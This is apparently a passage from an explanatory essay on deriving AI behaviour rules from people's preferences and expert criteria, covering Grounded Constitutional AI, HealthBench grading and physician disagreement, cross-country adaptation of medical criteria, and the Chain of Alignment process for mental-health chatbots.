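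The rules capture some of the information in the choices but lose a good deal of it. Someone who knew the labels were reversed could have scored 73% just by taking the opposite of GPT-4o's unaided answer. Different sets of rules can also fit the same choices equally well, so a plausible list is not proof of what annotators had in mind.

A developer can use the method to see how groups differ by extracting rules from each group's choices separately, and Findeis and colleagues apply it to PRISM for this purpose. In the example above, the rule about religious comfort would remain in a list drawn only from the people who hold it. Two lists may also differ because the groups talked about different subjects, or because the program happened to keep different wordings. A developer can check this by predicting each group's choices with the other group's rules. If those predictions are as accurate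 as predictions from the group's own rules, the difference between the lists is weak evidence that the groups' preferences differ.

### Adding people's reasons

An annotator's choice between two answers is often consistent with several rules. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask what this means, and the annotator prefers the longer one. A program might infer a rule in favour of detail, but the annotator's written reason was that the shorter answer seemed snarky and dismissive.

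Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from such explanations. A language model rewrites each one as a general rule, a program groups similar rules, and the model summarises the most typical rules in each group. The program then scores each rule by how well it predicts the recorded choices. It divides by the number of relevant pairs plus 9, so that a rule can't score well on just a handful of cases. The rule about sources in the table would score 30/49, or 61%, and the one about medicines 4/13, or 31%.

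The explanations come from HelpSteer2, a public collection of preference data. Bell and colleagues take half of the final rules from it and half from PRISM's written statements, because the two sources contain different concerns. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of PRISM's statements and 0.7% of HelpSteer2's explanations. Words related to safety appeared in 10.7% of PRISM's statements and 2.5% of HelpSteer2's explanations. HelpSteer2's annotators mentioned directness more often. The contributors were different people, which may account for some of the gap. But annotators also have little reason to mention discrimination when neither answer they are comparing discriminates. Similarly, they can't choose a traditional answer if no model has written one.

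When 51 people saw a list of ten rules from each method, 41 preferred the grounded list for their own use and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. When another 50 people rated the rules one at a time, neither list had a significant advantage on either question. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that the older method's list, drawn from HelpSteer2 alone, left out subjects that people expected to find. All 70 comments that gave valuing safety, ethics or fairness as a reason favoured the grounded list, though a few people rejected it because they disliked its rules on safety or fairness. The grounded list differed both in using explanations and in including PRISM's statements, so the result doesn't show that the explanations helped.

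The choice of list affected behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model trained on the grounded rules made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model.

Fifty-one survey participants can't approve rules on behalf of a country, and the people whose statements went into the list never saw the result. Bell and colleagues therefore describe the rules as candidates and advise developers to put them to the people affected before training on them. People can review ten sentences more easily than 233,319 comparisons, but somebody still needs to ask what the ten sentences leave out.

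## Physicians who set the standard for patients

Bell and colleagues would ask the people affected to review an AI system's rules. For health advice, OpenAI instead deliberately chose a narrow group, physicians, to set the standard. Its HealthBench (2025) tests language models on 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the criteria for scoring the answers.

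The argument for choosing physicians is that many health questions have right answers that most people don't know. A handful of pharmacists, for example, would judge whether two medicines are safe together better than a representative sample of the public would. MedEthEx relied on ethicists for a similar reason, but a physician's expertise is easier to check than an ethicist's, because drug trials and patients' recoveries can prove a physician wrong.

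### How criteria become a score

Each conversation has its own list of criteria. A physician describes something an answer should contain or avoid, and gives it between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used HealthBench to test the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. In their examples, an answer earns 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. Half of their questions had 12 or more criteria, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

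GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the highest possible total. This table lists example criteria for answering a user who has missed a dose of warfarin and asks what to do. Only the last one comes from HealthBench, and the others are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
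| Advises calling the clinic that prescribed the drug | +6 | met | – |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +7 | met | – |
| Asks when the missed dose was due | +5 | – | met |
| Uses words a layperson understands | +2 | met | met |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | met | – |
| Total, out of 20 | | 7 | 7 |

Both answers score 35%, although B is only unhelpful and A could cause dangerous bleeding. Good advice elsewhere in the answer can make up for breaking the rule against doubling the dose, as it can in a reward model. A developer who wants the rule to work as a constraint has to count breaches separately, and even that count includes only the errors that a physician foresaw. Agnoli and colleagues counted them separately for Google's summaries, which earned 38.2% of the available points. Of the summaries for which physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to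 avoid, 22.2% contained such a claim.

### How often physicians agree

To check the grading, OpenAI had physicians read models' answers and mark whether the answers met 34 shared criteria, covering important behaviour such as sending people to emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had two verdicts, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random in that proportion would have agreed on about 65% of cases. The physicians actually agreed on 77.5%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36, well below the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues' annotators reached with detailed guidelines.

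The automated grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. In a random sample of 3,000 graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.707 between the grader and physicians, and 0.681 between physicians. This small lead doesn't show that the grader has better judgement. A program that always gave the majority's verdict would agree with individual physicians more often than they agree with one another, because it would never be in the minority.

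Disagreement also limits the accuracy any learner can reach, since a single verdict can't match two physicians who disagree. The limit depends on how the dissent is spread across cases. If 13% of physicians dissented from the majority on every case, two randomly chosen physicians would disagree about 22.6% of the time, and a learner that always gave the majority's verdict would match a random physician on 87% of cases. If physicians were instead unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the rest, two of them would disagree 22.5% of the time, but no learner could match a random physician on more than 77.5% of cases on average.

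The limit for these cases is between 77.5% and 87%, and finding it would take many more than two verdicts per case. A developer can also report contested cases separately. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge medical urgency, makes this possible by separating cases on which physicians agree from ambiguous ones.

Differences in physicians' strictness explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion, which leaves 81.8% specific to the case. Missing information has a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked relevant details, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Fuller conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although this factor explained only about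 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't be used to distinguish label noise from considered differences of opinion.

### Criteria written for another health system

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who together cover 60 countries and 49 languages, an average of only about four physicians per country. HealthBench's criteria are all in English, which may disadvantage answers in other languages. In exploratory checks for *Judging the Judges* (2026), Spanish answers to Spanish prompts often scored lower than English answers, and translating the criteria into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' scores.

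Translation doesn't remove assumptions about the health system. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations to Japan, using a language model to draft the changes and Japanese physicians to revise them. For example, they replaced a foreign emergency number with 119 and American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones. They then graded 18 models under the adapted criteria and under a plain translation.

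The models' ranking stayed similar, but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated its work. Some of the difference may come from clearer wording. But advice that was right for Japan also lost credit under the translated criteria, which is a mismatch error.

### Replies to people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped improve ChatGPT's replies to users in distress. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated the safety of models' replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations. They found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm,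 and 42% fewer to users who seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. How far that exceeds chance depends on the share of undesirable replies, which OpenAI doesn't report. If half the replies were undesirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If only a fifth were, chance would produce 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. The overall improvement is more certain than the rating of any single reply because it is averaged over hundreds of replies.

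Agreement may also depend on what clinicians are judging. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early round of VERA-MH, a project that tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 48% of the time for how well a chatbot had detected the risk, but only 36% of the time for whether it had acted appropriately. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports much better agreement in a later round of 90 conversations, with a reliability of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Low agreement in a first attempt therefore doesn't prove that experts can't agree.

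### Medical facts and patients' values

Detecting that someone is suicidal is mostly a factual matter, while deciding whether to override their wish to be left alone also involves values. Most medical criteria mix facts and values. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's shared criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, and the majority vote classed 70% as normative. The models agreed only moderately, so the figure is rough. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria with more normative wording, but the wording explained only about 1% of the variation. Even where physicians agree, patients may disagree with them, as residents may with the notice board's moderators.

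OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that physicians helped shape how urgently the chatbot encourages users to see a clinician. Suppose a user's symptoms have a 1 in 200 chance of being an emergency. Physicians are the right people to estimate that chance, but whether the user should go to hospital tonight also depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted visit.

If missing an emergency is 1,000 times worse than a wasted visit, the expected harm of staying at home equals that of five wasted visits, so the user should go. A user who would lose a day's pay and face a large bill might consider a missed emergency only 100 times worse. The expected harm of staying at home is then half that of a wasted visit, so waiting makes sense. Physicians who expect blame for missed emergencies but don't pay for wasted visits may be too cautious for this user, even if they estimate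 the risk perfectly.

Respect for a patient's wishes raises a similar problem. A physician can tell a dying patient that more chemotherapy would probably add six weeks of life, but medical training doesn't determine how much those weeks should matter to the patient. In Coyne's terms, physicians can supply evidence about the effects of treatment without having authority over what the patient should want. A criterion that gives points for urging the patient to continue treats the ability to supply that evidence as if it were the same as having that authority.

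### When patients and clinicians rate the same answers

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested Google chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The study included 866 conversations with 802 American adults. Participants reported how prepared and satisfied they felt, and clinicians rated a sample of the conversations for qualities such as safety and completeness. The two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated.

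This result shows that a developer can't use satisfied patients as evidence of safe advice. It doesn't show that patients and clinicians hold different norms, because the two groups answered different questions. The researchers tested only whether correlations exceeded 0.3, so weaker links would not have counted as significant. Clinicians also rated over 90% of the conversations as safe throughout, so there was little variation for patients' ratings to correlate with.

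Other comparisons asked both groups more similar questions, with mixed results. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), clinicians tended to rate an AI's conversations more favourably than patients did on the criteria both groups used. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a review of research on empathy, describes a lupus study in which rheumatologists rated ChatGPT-4 significantly higher than human professionals only in Chinese, while patients did so only in English.

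Patients and physicians mostly agreed in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, where both groups most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro best and Google Search worst. But the reliability of a single physician's ratings was only 0.109, and averaging the ratings of five physicians raised it to 0.379. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, reaching 0.8 would take about 33 physicians. A developer who relies on one expert per answer may therefore learn little about what physicians in general think of that answer.

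These comparisons mainly concern the quality and manner of answers. To test whether patients and clinicians differ in values, researchers would have to give both groups the same medical facts and ask how cautious the answer should be. In 2026, OpenAI compared answers by GPT-5.5 Instant, older models and physicians. Only physicians rated the answers, even on how helpful they were for making a health decision, and they rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers highest.

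### The public sets the aims and experts write the rules

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) propose that the public decide what a chatbot should achieve when it discusses mental health, and that experts decide what behaviour would achieve it. This separates two questions that are combined when someone chooses between two replies. That person must also predict the replies' effects, so their choice may reflect a mistaken prediction instead of a different aim.

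1. About 300 Americans propose good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 turns statements with broad support across demographic groups into draft objectives.
2. Seven mental-health experts improve the drafts.
3. About 300 Americans vote on the result. An objective remains if it has more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the least supportive group.
4. The experts write 9 to 27 rules for each of three levels of risk, with help from GPT-4, and judge whether each rule would help or hinder each objective.
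5. GPT-4o scores how well a reply follows each rule, from −1 to 1, and a program takes a weighted average.

A rule's weight is the share of experts who think the rule helps an objective minus the share who think it hinders that objective, averaged over all objectives. One objective is to prevent users from forming a clinically inaccurate view of mental health, and a rule written for it forbids promising that a recommendation "will" improve symptoms. Suppose that rule has a weight of 0.6 and a rule about highlighting the user's strengths has a weight of 0.2. A reply that highlights the user's strengths but promises improvement scores (0.2 − 0.6)/0.8, or −0.5.

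Support for each set of objectives was 96% to 98% overall and at least 92% in every demographic group. To test the rules, experts judged how well 65 replies served the objectives. Their ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.84. When one reply served the objectives and another didn't, the automated scores put the two in the correct order 96% of the time.

Experts' personal support for a rule correlated slightly negatively (−0.17) with how useful the rule was for predicting these ratings, while their judgements of its effect on the objectives correlated slightly positively (0.23). This gives the division of labour some support, because it suggests that experts are more useful when they predict effects than when they say which rules they favour. The evidence is weak because there were only 65 replies.

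Konya and colleagues did not train a model with the scores or measure what happened to users, so the experts' predictions about what helps people in distress remain untested. The public voted on the objectives but not on the rules or replies. The participants were also unusually optimistic about AI. Only 19% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% of Americans in a 2023 survey.

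An earlier mental-health policy, developed by a similar process, had only 76% public support. Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because people agree on aims more readily than on policies. But hardly anyone would vote against an aim as general as "the user avoids impulsive actions", and the process was designed to leave out aims that divide people.

People are more likely to disagree when two popular aims conflict. For example, a suicidal user may beg the chatbot not to suggest contacting anyone, so that respecting the user's wishes conflicts with reducing the danger. The public ranked the objectives by importance, but the scoring formula gives them all equal weight. The experts' rules and this equal weighting therefore determine how the conflict is resolved, although it is partly a question of values. To let the public decide, a developer would have to ask people about such conflicts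 directly and use their answers in the score.
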